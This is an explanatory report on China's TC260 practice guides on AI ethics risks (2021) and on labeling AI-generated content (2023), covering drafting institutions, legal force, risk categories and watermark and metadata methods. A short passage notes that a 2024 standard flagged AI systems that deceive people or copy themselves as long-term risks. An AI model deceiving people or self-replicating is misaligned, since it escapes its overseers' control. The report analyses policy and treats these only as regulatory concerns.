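# China's TC260 practice guides on AI ethics risks (2021) and on labeling AI-generated content (2023)

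## TC260, its practice guides and the institutions that drafted these two

TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. In January 2021 it issued a guide on preventing "ethical security risks" in artificial intelligence, and in August 2023 another on how providers of generative AI services should label their systems' output. Both belong to a non-binding series called the Cybersecurity Standards Practice Guide (网络安全标准实践指南). The ethics guide is still advisory, but detailed labeling methods became compulsory in September 2025 under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with three other bodies.

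The two guides are not binding, so much of their weight comes from the institutions behind them. The committee and its leadership are easy to identify, but the drafters are much less so.

### The committee and the CAC

China's official standards body is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The State Council, the country's cabinet, created it in 2001, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) administers it. SAC represents China in the international standards organizations ISO and IEC and organizes domestic technical committees, including TC260. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the US and UK AI safety institutes, identifies TC260 as the most promising partner on standards. It also cautions that TC260 covers so many technologies that outsiders would do best to seek out the particular people who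 have worked on AI safety standards.

TC260 divides its work among working groups. The one closest to AI is the Special Working Group on Emerging Technology Security Standards, which also handles quantum computing, blockchain and cloud computing. The groups meet at "standards weeks". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported that the September 2025 week in Kunming included a plenary, seven working group sessions and a symposium on standards and industry. It was attended by more than 900 Chinese participants and over 30 foreign experts from the international committees on related subjects. SESEC (2026) published an agenda for the first standards week of 2026 that lists the standards under discussion in each group, including proposals, drafts and texts already open for public comment.

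TC260 formally belongs to the standards administration, but much of its leadership comes from the CAC. In April 2025, when SESEC reported on a committee meeting in Suzhou, Wang Jingtao was both deputy director of the CAC and chair of TC260. Wang was on the program again, as the CAC's deputy director, at the March 2026 plenary. The overlap predates both guides. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a notice from an American technology trade office in Beijing, describes the first meeting of TC260's second committee. Wang Xiujun, a CAC vice minister, presided, and Lu Wei, then the CAC's minister, gave a keynote speech alongside the head of AQSIQ, the quality inspection agency that SAMR later replaced. According to USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*, the speakers at a later meeting included Zhao Zeliang, who was then vice chairman of TC260,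 chief engineer of the CAC and head of its cybersecurity bureau.

The CAC had senior people inside the committee and did not need to lobby it from outside, though this does not prove that the CAC dictated any particular document. The CAC began as an office for controlling online content and has since become China's leading AI regulator, and its interests in the two fields overlap. Four bodies divided the work on the mandatory labeling standard of 2025: the CAC proposed it, TC260 took on the work, and SAMR and SAC issued it.

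TC260 issued both guides as the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (全国信息安全标准化技术委员会). In the six months after the labeling guide, it changed "information security" in its name to "cybersecurity" (网络安全). The new name was in use by 29 February 2024, the date on the cover of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). English translations of the new name vary; a common one is "National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity". Both names and the title of the ethics guide contain the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security" in Mandarin. That is why a guide about fairness and individual rights has "security" in its English title.

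Practice guides can also be issued in the name of TC260's secretariat. Mok's (2023) entry for the labeling guide, in *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Practice Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards*, lists the secretariat as the issuer, but the cover of the February 2024 document has the name of the full committee.

### Four ranks of document

Chinese standards documents differ in rank, which helps a company determine which ones it can safely ignore. National standards rank highest, and their numbers begin with GB, for *guobiao* ("national standard"). GB alone marks a mandatory standard and GB/T a recommended one. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an article and translation from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that mandatory standards have nearly the authority of law and can matter more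 than the law itself to compliance staff, because they settle technical details that legal provisions leave open. Documents that TC260 publishes in its own name rank below the national standards.

| Rank | Issuer | Example | Formal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guide | TC260 or its secretariat | Labeling guide, 25 August 2023 | Advice |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 | TC260-003, 29 February 2024 | Less authority than a national standard |
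| Recommended standard (GB/T) | SAMR and SAC | GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025 | Recommended nationwide |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | SAMR and SAC | GB 45438-2025, in force since 1 September 2025 | Compulsory, close to law |

A text can move to a higher rank. TC260-003, the February 2024 document, covers the safety of generative AI services, including their training data and outputs. Fourteen months later, SAMR issued a recommended national standard with almost the same title, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025).

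Formal rank is only a rough measure of practical force, though, as TC260-003 shows. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require providers to test their models and submit them to the CAC before release. The regulations don't specify the content of the tests, so TC260-003 did. A provider could in theory disregard a technical document, but the CAC could then keep its model off the market. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, introduced its translation of TC260-003 as a set of processes that Chinese AI companies "must adopt". CSET was less sure about the document's higher-ranking successor, a GB/T standard. In the preface to its translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, CSET wrote that it was unclear whether the stricter measures could be enforced, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration"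 among Chinese developers.

The two practice guides have the same rank, but the difference in how closely they are tied to binding law probably matters more. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023) explains that regulations already required providers of generative AI to label images, videos and other output when the labeling guide appeared. Those regulations had taken effect ten days earlier. Following the guide was optional, but it gave a provider something to point to if the CAC asked questions. The ethics guide was less closely tied to law. SESEC's notice of its publication relates it to the requirements of Chinese "laws, regulations and social values" in general, with no single provision that a developer could satisfy by following it.

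TC260 still uses practice guides to fill in the details of binding rules. In August 2025, days before labeling became compulsory, it issued six guides on file metadata, metadata security and the detection of AI-generated content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025).

The boundary between the two lower ranks is not always clear. The ethics guide is numbered TC260-PG-20211A, where "PG" evidently stands for practice guide. The ethics guidelines that TC260 published in May 2026 are numbered TC260-005, which fits the series of technical documents, but SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) calls them a practice guideline. The label matters little in that case because the 2026 text creates no new rules.

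### The drafting record

Chinese standards documents often list their drafting units, the institutions and companies that wrote the text or supported the writing. No such list has turned up for either guide, so the lead institution, supporting units and individual authors remain unidentified. SESEC's notice of the ethics guide lists TC260 as the issuer but no drafters, and Mok's entry for the labeling guide lists only the secretariat. This gap in the evidence does not suggest that TC260 withheld the names, since either guide may well list them in its front matter.

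The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that develops standards for electronics and information technology, is an obvious guess to fill the gap. It has close ties to TC260. It co-hosted the standards week in Kunming, and its website carried TC260's 2019 white paper on AI security, as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) records. The two bodies are also hard to tell apart as authors. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* credits CESI with a May 2023 white paper on AI safety standardization and elsewhere credits TC260 with a 2023 white paper of nearly the same title, and these appear to be the same document.

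CESI's role is on record for some publications, such as its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, which came out in the same year as the ethics guide and for which it was the "compiling unit" (编写单位). But that white paper covers the whole field of AI standards, and neither CESI's work on it nor its closeness to the committee shows that it drafted the practice guides. CESI may have led the drafting of both guides, one or neither.

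If the lists do surface, the mix of institutions on them will be worth reading closely, because each type has something different to offer and to gain:

- **State institutes** know the procedures and the existing body of standards. CESI also takes part in international standardization, so it can keep a Chinese text in line with work abroad or deliberately apart from it. An institute under the industry ministry has reason to care about the growth of the industry as well as its control, and its priorities need not match those of the CAC.
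- **Universities** can supply research on ethics, law or watermarking. In return their scholars get a channel to policymakers, and a credit on an official document adds to their standing.
- **Companies** know what a requirement would cost to build and where it would fail. They also have the most obvious stake, since a firm in the drafting group can press for methods that its products already use. Voluntary schemes can pay off commercially too. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that developers join the safety evaluations of another state institute largely because a good score helps them sell.

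These general expectations about types of institution are not evidence of who drafted the two guides. The missing names also cannot be inferred from the drafters of other TC260 standards, because the committee draws on hundreds of people and a group that wrote about training data may not have written about ethics or labels.

Even a complete list of drafters would show only who took part, or at least whom TC260 chose to credit, and not who wrote each clause. A list with several AI developers and no university would suggest a different kind of document from a list made up of state institutes. But a company that supplied half the technical text can appear beside one that sent one person to one meeting. Some lists also omit individuals. A draft standard on data annotation, which CSET translated as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, lists its drafting organizations but leaves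 the space for people blank. The foreword of GB 45438-2025, the mandatory labeling standard, lists no drafting units, only the central cyberspace office as the body that proposed and manages it.

A list of drafting units cannot identify who made the decisions, as two changes to TC260-003 show. Between the draft of October 2023 and the final text of February 2024, it gained a clause that requires a security assessment of the supply chain for the hardware that Chinese models run on. The February text also encouraged developers to attend to long-term risks, such as AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but the first draft of the national standard based on it left that language out. A drafter, a reviewer or an official at the CAC may have made each of these choices, and the list would look the same in every case.

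Comparing successive drafts is more informative on this point because it at least shows what changed and when. For the labeling guide, the comparison would cover only a short period, because TC260 circulated a draft in August 2023 and released the final version on August 25. Outsiders had less than four weeks to influence the text.

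## The 2021 guide on AI ethics risks: its text and what followed

The ethics guide covers every form of AI in every sector. SESEC says it is meant for organizations and people who research, develop, design, manufacture, deploy or apply AI. The guide defines its terms and describes the risks, but concentrates on how to prevent them. It sets basic requirements for everyone, then gives separate guidance for four stages: research and development, design and manufacture, deployment, and use.

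Freshfields' *China “standardises” AI ethics*, a law firm's commentary from the month the guide came out, traces the guide to TC260's white paper of October 2019. According to CSET's summary, the white paper describes the state of Chinese standards on AI security and safety, lists all of them in an appendix and gives examples of security work by Chinese technology companies and IBM. Xu (2021), in *Artificial intelligence developers, suppliers in China receive guidelines on ethical risks*, also mentions a 2019 document as the guide's basis, but says it "advocates fairness, security and protection of privacy". That sounds more like a statement of principles than a survey of standards, so the two accounts may refer to different documents. Freshfields notes that the guide also cites the OECD's 2019 principles on AI.

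### Five kinds of risk

Freshfields quotes a passage in which TC260 warns that AI has affected social values, infringed individual rights and equality, and blurred the boundaries of responsibility. SESEC's notice lists the same four risks. Neither mentions loss of control, a fifth category that appears in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a set of slides by 中国电子信息产业发展研究院 (CCID), a think tank under the industry ministry. The slides list the 2021 guide among China's "important compliance references" but do not cite it as the source of the five categories. Since the other four closely match TC260's warning, CCID probably took all five from the guide. The definitions in the table are CCID's, and the examples are hypothetical.

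| Risk | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (失控性风险) | AI's behavior and effects go beyond what people planned for, understand and can control | A trading system keeps learning after release and places orders that its makers can neither explain nor stop |
| Social harm (社会性风险) | Misuse, abuse or technical limits damage public order | A fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money |
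| Infringement of rights (侵权性风险) | AI directly violates a person's rights and interests | A shopping app collects face scans that it does not need |
| Discrimination (歧视性风险) | AI produces unjust judgments or decisions about a particular group | A hiring tool marks women down because most past hires were men |
| Unclear responsibility (责任性风险) | After harm occurs, it is hard to settle who is responsible | A driverless car hits a cyclist, and the carmaker, software supplier and owner blame one another |

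Loss of control has a broad meaning here. It would include a system that drifts from its makers' expectations and that they cannot correct. CCID also includes a slower process, in which people stop judging for themselves because they hand their thinking to machines or trust algorithms blindly. A doctor who no longer questions a diagnostic tool would be an example, even if the tool works as designed.

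The definition leaves open whether a system must exceed all three limits to count as out of control, or just one. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network arrives at its outputs, so if a gap in understanding were enough, almost every modern AI system would be out of control. Requiring all three would limit the category to rare and serious failures. CCID's wording joins the three with "and", which favors this narrower reading, but the slides give no test for any of them.

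*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI and started from the ordinary meaning of "control". It distinguished a system that fails to follow rules or human wishes from people who lose the ability to manage the system. TC260 itself now uses the term for a more extreme risk. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, and the preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI will develop in ways people can neither foresee nor control.

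### Who should do what

Freshfields gives the most detailed account of the guide's recommendations. The four stages make it fairly clear who would have to carry out each one, although Freshfields does not sort them by role.

Under the 2021 guide, researchers and developers should record key decisions, such as the choice of datasets and algorithms, and set up ways to trace ethical risks. Without such records, an investigator who finds a biased result may be unable to tell whether the data, the algorithm or something after release caused it.

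Designers and manufacturers should build in failsafe mechanisms, including a way for a person to intervene manually, and there should be a review after any incident. Because they know the product best, they have to be the first to explain its functions, limitations, security risks and possible effects "in an accurate, complete and unambiguous manner". Deployers then have to pass the explanation on to users.

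Deployers have the most to do, because they deal with the public:

- In public services, financial services, health, welfare and education, they should not rely on AI as the sole basis for decisions.
- They should offer an alternative without AI, in other sectors too. This applies where AI is objectively unsuitable, for instance because of a physical disability, and also where the user simply prefers not to use it.
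- They should provide channels for feedback and complaints that users can easily reach.

The guide has a separate stage for users, but the recommendations that Freshfields lists for them include only protections, not duties. The guide also recommends that everyone involved practice "agile governance" throughout a product's life, adjusting safeguards as the product changes so that risk keeps falling.

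These recommendations specify what to do but are vague about how much is enough. Freshfields found the guide less structured on governance than comparable frameworks in Singapore and Hong Kong. The guide was also far less detailed on explanations than the guidance that Britain's data protection regulator wrote with the Alan Turing Institute.

### A loan application under the guide

Suppose a bank buys an AI model that scores loan applicants. The developer trained it on ten years of past lending, mostly to salaried workers in large cities. Under the guide, the developer's researchers would record that choice of data and their reasons for it. Its product team would tell the bank in plain terms that the scores are less reliable for farmers and the self-employed, and would give bank staff a way to override a score or switch the system off.

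The bank would then tell applicants that it uses AI and how this could affect them. Lending is a financial service, so a loan officer would have to consider evidence besides the score. Applicants could apply at a branch if a visual impairment kept them from completing the app's identity check, or if they just disliked the app. Anyone who suspected an unfair refusal could complain. If many farmers complained, the bank could intervene manually to stop automatic scoring for farmers while the developer checked its records for the cause.

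This case involves at least three of the five risks. The model may discriminate against rural applicants, the bank may misuse their personal data, and the bank and the developer may each hold the other responsible. The records help with the last problem only if the bank can obtain them, and Freshfields' summary includes no duty to share them.

The rule about the sole basis for decisions has a bigger weakness. An officer who approves every score after a ten-second glance satisfies its wording, and the guide apparently has no test of whether a human review is genuine. The duty to explain is also limited. It covers how the system works and what it might do, but not why the bank refused a particular farmer's loan. A bank could follow every recommendation on the list and still leave that farmer not knowing what to change before applying again.

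### Did the guide lead to enforceable rules?

Freshfields found nothing new in the guide's general principles, which resembled those from the EU, Singapore's monetary authority and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner. It thought more highly of the guide's "specific, actionable recommendations". The loan case supports both judgments, since the bank could not infer from a commitment to fairness alone that it should keep a branch route open.

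The firm also said it would not be "overly surprising" if people later saw the guide as a first step toward enforceable regulation. The precedent it had in mind was TC260's non-binding 2017 specification on personal information, which had become the basis for a draft privacy law by October 2020. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI had also proposed eventual regulation.

The next major ethics document came from a different body, a national committee on AI governance, which published ethical norms for "new generation" AI on 25 September 2021. The science ministry (科技部) posted them as *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, addressed to people who manage, research, supply or use AI. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the research institute Merics, considered them the first government specification on AI ethics, according to Shen's South China Morning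 Post (SCMP) article *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*.

TC260's guide was by then more than eight months old. Arcesati's description can still be right if "government specification" means a statement of state policy, which advice from a standards committee is not. The headline's broader "for the first time" is harder to defend. Either way, the guide had drawn little attention outside a specialist audience. The two texts overlap on some points, including a right to opt out of AI-driven decisions, which the SCMP article mentions. But the norms' stated basis is the State Council's plan and an earlier set of governance principles. The norms were also no more enforceable than the guide. According to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), they specify no method of enforcement and no punishments.

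Stricter rules followed in April 2026, when the industry ministry and nine other departments issued trial measures on ethics review. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls them a "guideline" in English, which understates their force. The draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other organizations that create AI models or systems to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the work. The committee had to confirm that the technology did not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviews under the final version focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. Reviewers also examine specifics such as the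 criteria for selecting training data.

The industry ministry followed up in May with a pilot program for ethics review and related services (周, 2026, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动*). Ethics documents have also appeared for particular technologies, most recently robots. Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) announced guidelines on developing intelligent robots on 1 December.

The review measures have a different origin from the outcome Freshfields had imagined, though they resemble it. Their first article bases them on China's general rules for ethics in science and technology, which also cover other fields of research. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted by Yao (2026) in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, likewise called them an extension and refinement of the country's "sci-tech ethics institutional framework". The guide recommends particular safeguards to everyone from researchers to users, whereas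 the measures require organizations to submit their own work to a committee. In the loan case, a committee might ask the developer why it trained the model on urban borrowers, but nothing in the published summaries of the measures would oblige the bank to offer a branch appointment.

For the applicant, the closest thing to an enforceable version of the guide is the Personal Information Protection Law. In force since November 2021, it lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has a major effect on their rights and interests. Freshfields had cited a draft of this law as a precedent, and that draft was public before TC260 issued the guide. So Freshfields was right that China would move from advice to regulation, but the guide does not seem to have led to that regulation.

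### TC260's second attempt in 2026

TC260 returned to the subject five years later, publishing a draft of its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, numbered TC260-005, on 17 April 2026. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) gives 26 April as the deadline for comments. TC260 published the final text on 19 May. SESEC describes it as a reference that combines existing law and common industry practice, chiefly to help smaller companies avoid causing harm and limit their compliance costs.

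| | 2021 guide | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Harm to social values, rights and fairness; unclear responsibility; probably loss of control | Weaker human control; disorder; overreliance and disconnection; discrimination and polarization; harm to life, health and rights; strain on the environment |
| Roles | Researchers and developers; designers and manufacturers; deployers; users | Application developers; service providers; users |
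| Human control | Failsafes and manual intervention; AI not the sole basis for decisions in five fields | Emergency intervention; people able to supervise and correct AI at key stages |
| Records | Key research and development decisions | Traceability |
| Refusing AI | Alternatives without AI | Right to opt out |
| Drafters | Not identified | Tsinghua University, CESI, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and others |

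The newer list of risks reflects how AI had changed since the 2021 guide. Chatbots had become companions as well as tools, and the guidelines advise people to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and not as a replacement for human contact, according to Jiang and Shi (2026) in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*. The environmental category seems to have been a late addition. The April draft had five risks and six principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines*. The final text has six risks, including "systemic ecological stress", and nine principles, according to the official summary in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).

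Unclear responsibility is no longer a separate risk category, although developers still have to keep their work traceable. The draft was more specific, with audit logs for design decisions and a mechanism for recalling products after incidents. It also said that developers should not build AI applications mainly to replace human workers. The official summary of the final text omits this point, perhaps only because the summary is short. The drafters were certainly thinking about job displacement. Jiang and Shi quote Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, who named it as one of the problems that AI has made more prominent.

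The 2026 text gives users duties to use AI in moderation, obey the law and protect themselves. The draft included a duty not to use it for deception, forgery or harassment. The 2026 text explicitly ranks national interest and social order above individual well-being, SESEC reports. By contrast, the recommendations that Freshfields picked out of the 2021 guide mostly protect the individual affected by a decision.

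The two texts protect the loan applicant about equally. The 2026 guidelines list financial activities as a key scenario and address unfair algorithmic pricing, which could cover interest rates. But the official summary mentions only a right to opt out, not a duty to offer another way to apply, and opting out helps little if the app is the only way.

The clearest difference is in the drafters, since the 2026 list is public. It includes two large technology companies and a leading AI developer whose products the guidelines cover. That may help explain why the final version stays close to current practice, though staying close to it was also TC260's stated purpose.

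### Citations and resemblances

The documents of 2021 and 2026 all call for fairness, human control and respect for rights, as TC260's guide does, but this does not show that they derive from it. Freshfields had found the same ideas in foreign frameworks older than the guide, so later Chinese drafters could have taken them from many places. The September 2021 norms and the April 2026 review measures name other Chinese documents as their basis. The official interpretation of TC260-005 does not mention the 2021 guide, even though the same committee issued both. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* has separate guidance for developers, deployers, operators and users, much like the guide, but its preface names only the framework's two earlier versions as its foundation.

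Fewer documents actually cite the guide. CCID listed it as a compliance reference in April 2025, alongside the September 2021 norms. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide from January 2026 on the safe use of AI in all industries, cites it more substantially. Under the draft, an organization planning an AI application should weigh its effects on ethical security, the economy and society, and judge whether it is necessary and reasonable. For the ethical part, a note refers readers to the 2021 guide, TC260-PG-20211A. An annex also lists the guide among the documents whose contents the draft treats as indispensable to its own provisions.

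Other parts of the draft also resemble the 2021 guide, though the draft does not cite it for them. These include one-button human takeover, emergency shutdown and records of key decisions such as the choice of model and data sources. The draft also goes further than the guide on the weak point in the loan case. Where AI is involved in major decisions, testers should check whether the system is explainable and transparent, and whether its decisions remain reliable when someone tampers with the input. Two of China's largest lenders, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, are among the draft's drafting units. But the draft is only a practice guide, so its citation of the 2021 guide does not make that guide's recommendations binding on them.

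## The 2023 labeling guide: what providers were told to add to AI output

The labeling guide was narrower than the ethics guide. It specified details that the existing legal duty to label AI output had left open, such as the wording, the size of the label and the file format, in places down to the pixel.

### The legal duty

The duty began with rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued the rules in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Their labeling articles appear in English in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws:

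- Article 16 applies to everything that a service generates or edits. The provider must add a mark by technical means, without getting in the user's way, and must keep logs.
- Article 17 requires a conspicuous label in a reasonable position if the output might confuse or mislead the public. It covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. For services outside this group, the provider only has to offer a labeling function and tell users about it.
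- Article 18 forbids everyone, not just providers, to delete, alter or conceal these labels by technical means.

The second set of regulations, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 12 requires providers to label images, videos and other generated content in line with the deep synthesis rules, and adds no new method of labeling. Under the official Chinese text, the measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those that supply a model through a programming interface (API). A laboratory that keeps its model in-house is exempt. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a provider and order it to correct the problem, then suspend the service if it refuses.

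Article 17 corresponds roughly to explicit labels, which users can readily see or hear, such as the words "Generated by AI". Article 16 corresponds roughly to implicit labels, which software can read but users do not readily notice. Article 16 does not require its mark to be hidden, but hiding it is the easiest way to keep it from bothering anyone.

### Three days for comments

TC260 published its draft on 8 August and closed the consultation on 11 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC 260 Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards*. The final text followed two weeks later. Three days was short even for a practice guide. Earlier that year, TC260's secretariat had allowed 18 days for comments on another in the series, a guide to assessing data security risks. (The contact for those comments had a CESI email address, so the institute apparently helped run the series.) The most likely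 reason for the hurry is that the Interim Measures were due to take effect on 15 August, and providers needed to know what an acceptable label looked like.

The consultation does not seem to have changed the guide much. Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), a law firm's note on the draft, gives the same minimum label sizes as Inside Privacy gives for the final version. Akin places the label in the corners of the screen, whereas Inside Privacy describes the corners only as preferable. TC260 may have relaxed the rule, or the two firms may have summarized the same sentence differently.

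### Labels that people can see

In a chat window, the provider could label AI output in one of two ways. The first was a line of text, such as "Generated by AI", below the output or the user's input box. This line had to stay on the screen, so a notice shown only at login was not enough. The second was an "explicit watermark", which was semi-transparent text spread evenly across the background. Inside Privacy gives 90% transparency as an example of a setting that keeps the watermark visible without spoiling the page.

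Calling this a watermark can be confusing, because the guide also uses the word for hidden signals. In *Digital watermark*, an article from the French data protection authority, Léautier (2023) similarly complains that the term can refer to several different practices in AI.

For images and videos, the text had to appear in the picture itself and either cover at least 0.3% of it or be at least 20 pixels tall. In a 1920×1080 video frame, 0.3% is about 6,221 pixels, or a strip 20 pixels tall and 312 wide. The words "Generated by AI" in type 20 pixels tall would be perhaps 150 pixels wide and cover some 3,000 pixels, less than half of that area, but they would still qualify because of their height.

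The gap between the two tests widens as pictures get larger. On a 1024×1024 image, 0.3% is 3,146 pixels, so the two tests require labels of about the same size. On a 3840×2160 frame, 0.3% is nearly 24,900 pixels, but the small label still passes, even though it is less than 1% of the frame's height and a viewer on a phone could easily miss it.

Under the guide, a provider should also tell users by text or voice when AI takes over a service from a person, if they might not notice the change. For example, a bank would need to give this notice if a voice system answers its phones after the call center staff go home at ten.

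These instructions were stricter than the law in one respect. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label only where content might mislead the public, which a picture of a cartoon dragon, for example, is unlikely to do. Inside Privacy mentions no such exception for images in the guide. A provider following the guide would label that picture too, without having to judge each image separately.

### Hidden watermarks

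For images, video and audio, the guide also called for an implicit watermark, a signal embedded in the pixels or the sound, because a visible label in a corner is easy to crop out. The watermark had to contain at least the service provider's name, and the provider had to have a tool or interface that could extract it.

TC260 allowed two families of technique for images. Spatial-domain methods change the pixels directly. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and in a simple version of the method, the software reads an even number as 0 and an odd number as 1. To store a 1 in a pixel with brightness 150, it changes the value to 151, a difference nobody can see. Eight pixels can store one letter of the provider's name. But saving the image as a compressed JPEG can shift many values by one or more, which scrambles the message. Better spatial methods spread each bit over many pixels, so a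 few errors do less harm.

Transform-domain methods describe each small block of an image as a mixture of patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, each with a certain strength. The software slightly adjusts the strength of a few patterns and then turns the description back into pixels. Each adjustment makes a faint change across the whole block. JPEG compression uses a similar description and discards mostly the finest patterns, so a watermark in the patterns of medium fineness has a good chance of surviving. These methods take more computation, and resizing or rotating the image can still keep detection software from finding the watermark.

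Providers had a similar choice for audio. A time-domain method changes individual points on the sound wave, while a transform-domain method makes very small changes to the strength of particular frequencies, a little like an equalizer. For video, providers could use a transform-domain method or a "spatiotemporal" method, which changes pixels within and across frames.

### How much of the file must still carry the mark

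Under the guide, any piece of an image that covered more than 50% of the original and measured at least 384×384 pixels had to contain the full watermark. So did any continuous 5 seconds of video and any continuous 10 seconds of audio.

A 1024×1024 image has 1,048,576 pixels, so a crop must have more than 524,288 to qualify:

| Crop, in pixels | Share of the original | Must it contain the full watermark? |
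|---|---|---|
| 1024×994 (bottom strip cut off) | 97.1% | Yes |
| 900×600 | 51.5% | Yes |
| 725×725 | 50.1% | Yes |
| 1024×512 | 50% exactly | No |
| 724×724 | 49.99% | No |
| 384×384 | 14.1% | No |

The crop in the first row could remove a visible label along the bottom edge, and the hidden mark would then have to identify the provider. The 384-pixel minimum matters only for smaller images, because any crop that keeps more than half the area of an image this size is over 512 pixels on each side. For example, a 512×300 crop of a 512×512 image keeps 58.6% of the area but is too short to qualify.

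The 50% rule is lenient on providers when pictures are large. A 2000×2000 portrait cropped from a 4000×3000 group scene is only a third of the original's area, so it would not have to contain the watermark, even though it is bigger than most pictures people share online.

A provider could meet the image threshold by tiling its message across the picture. If each tile is no more than 192 pixels on a side, every 384×384 window contains at least one whole tile. Repetition also works for video and audio. A 2.5-second mark repeated without a break will appear in full in any 5 seconds of video, and a 5-second mark repeated the same way will appear in full in any 10 seconds of audio.

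These thresholds apply to the original generated content. Inside Privacy lists none for compression, resizing or screenshots, which are at least as common as cropping when people share pictures. The fragile odd-and-even scheme, repeated in tiles, could therefore pass the cropping test but fail when a messaging app compresses the image. Deliberate removal is harder to prevent with any technique. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, considers watermarks harder to erase or forge than other means of identifying AI content, but notes that a motivated person can still degrade them.

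### The metadata field

If the output was saved as a file, the provider also had to add a label to the metadata, which contains details about the file such as its creation date. The guide prescribed the form `AIGC: {"ServiceProvider": value1, "Time": value2, "ContentID": value3}`, where AIGC stands for "AI-generated content", and set rules for the length and format of each value.

This label is easy to add, and any software that supports the format can read it without a special detector. It also holds more information than the watermark has to. An investigator can learn which company to ask from a watermark with only the provider's name, while the content ID can identify a particular output. The deep synthesis rules already required providers to keep logs and verify their users' real identities, so a provider could in principle use the content ID to trace a file to its log entry and then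 to a named person. TC260 presumably had this use in mind, at least in part. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* lists assisting regulators as one of the guide's purposes, along with guiding providers.

Metadata is also the easiest label to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, and converting or re-uploading a picture can also remove it. The label is easy to forge too, because none of the three values is a digital signature. Someone with basic editing software could write a false AIGC field into a genuine photograph.

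Using both a watermark and metadata makes up for some of this, and companies outside China do the same. OpenAI adds a watermark called SynthID and metadata in an open format, C2PA, to content from its tools. It warns that such signals do not guarantee that content is accurate, unedited or shown in the right context. The same is true of the Chinese labels, which identify where a picture came from but not whether it is misleading.

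### What the guide left open

The guide's largest gap was text. The label in a chat window is next to the answer, so a user who copies the answer into an email or a social media post leaves the label behind. The copied text had no other label, because the implicit watermark covered only images, video and audio, and the metadata field needs a file. It is unclear whether this satisfied Article 17, which lists writing tools and calls for the label to be on the content itself. TC260 may have held back because text is hard to mark. Readers can notice a changed letter more easily than a changed pixel, so hidden marks in text generally rely on steering the model's choice of words. A visible line at the start or end of the answer would have been easy, though, and the binding rules of 2025 included that option.

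Audio files had a similar problem. Inside Privacy lists no audible label for them, although Article 17 specifically mentions synthetic voices. An app could show "Generated by AI" on the screen while it played a cloned voice, but a person who received the clip from a friend would hear no warning.

The guide also offered no solution for labels that disappeared after the file left the provider, and it gave the provider no way to restore them. Article 18 bans removing labels, and deliberately cropping one out looks like a clear breach. It is less clear whether the ban covers an app that drops metadata from every photo to save space, since the article does not mention intent.

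It was also unclear who counted as the provider. If one company supplies a model through an API and another builds a chatbot on it, both may fit the definition, and either name could go into the watermark. Inside Privacy said it was uncertain how regulators would enforce the requirements against different parties. Someone who ran a freely downloadable model on a home computer for private use was not providing a service to the public, so the instructions did not apply to them.

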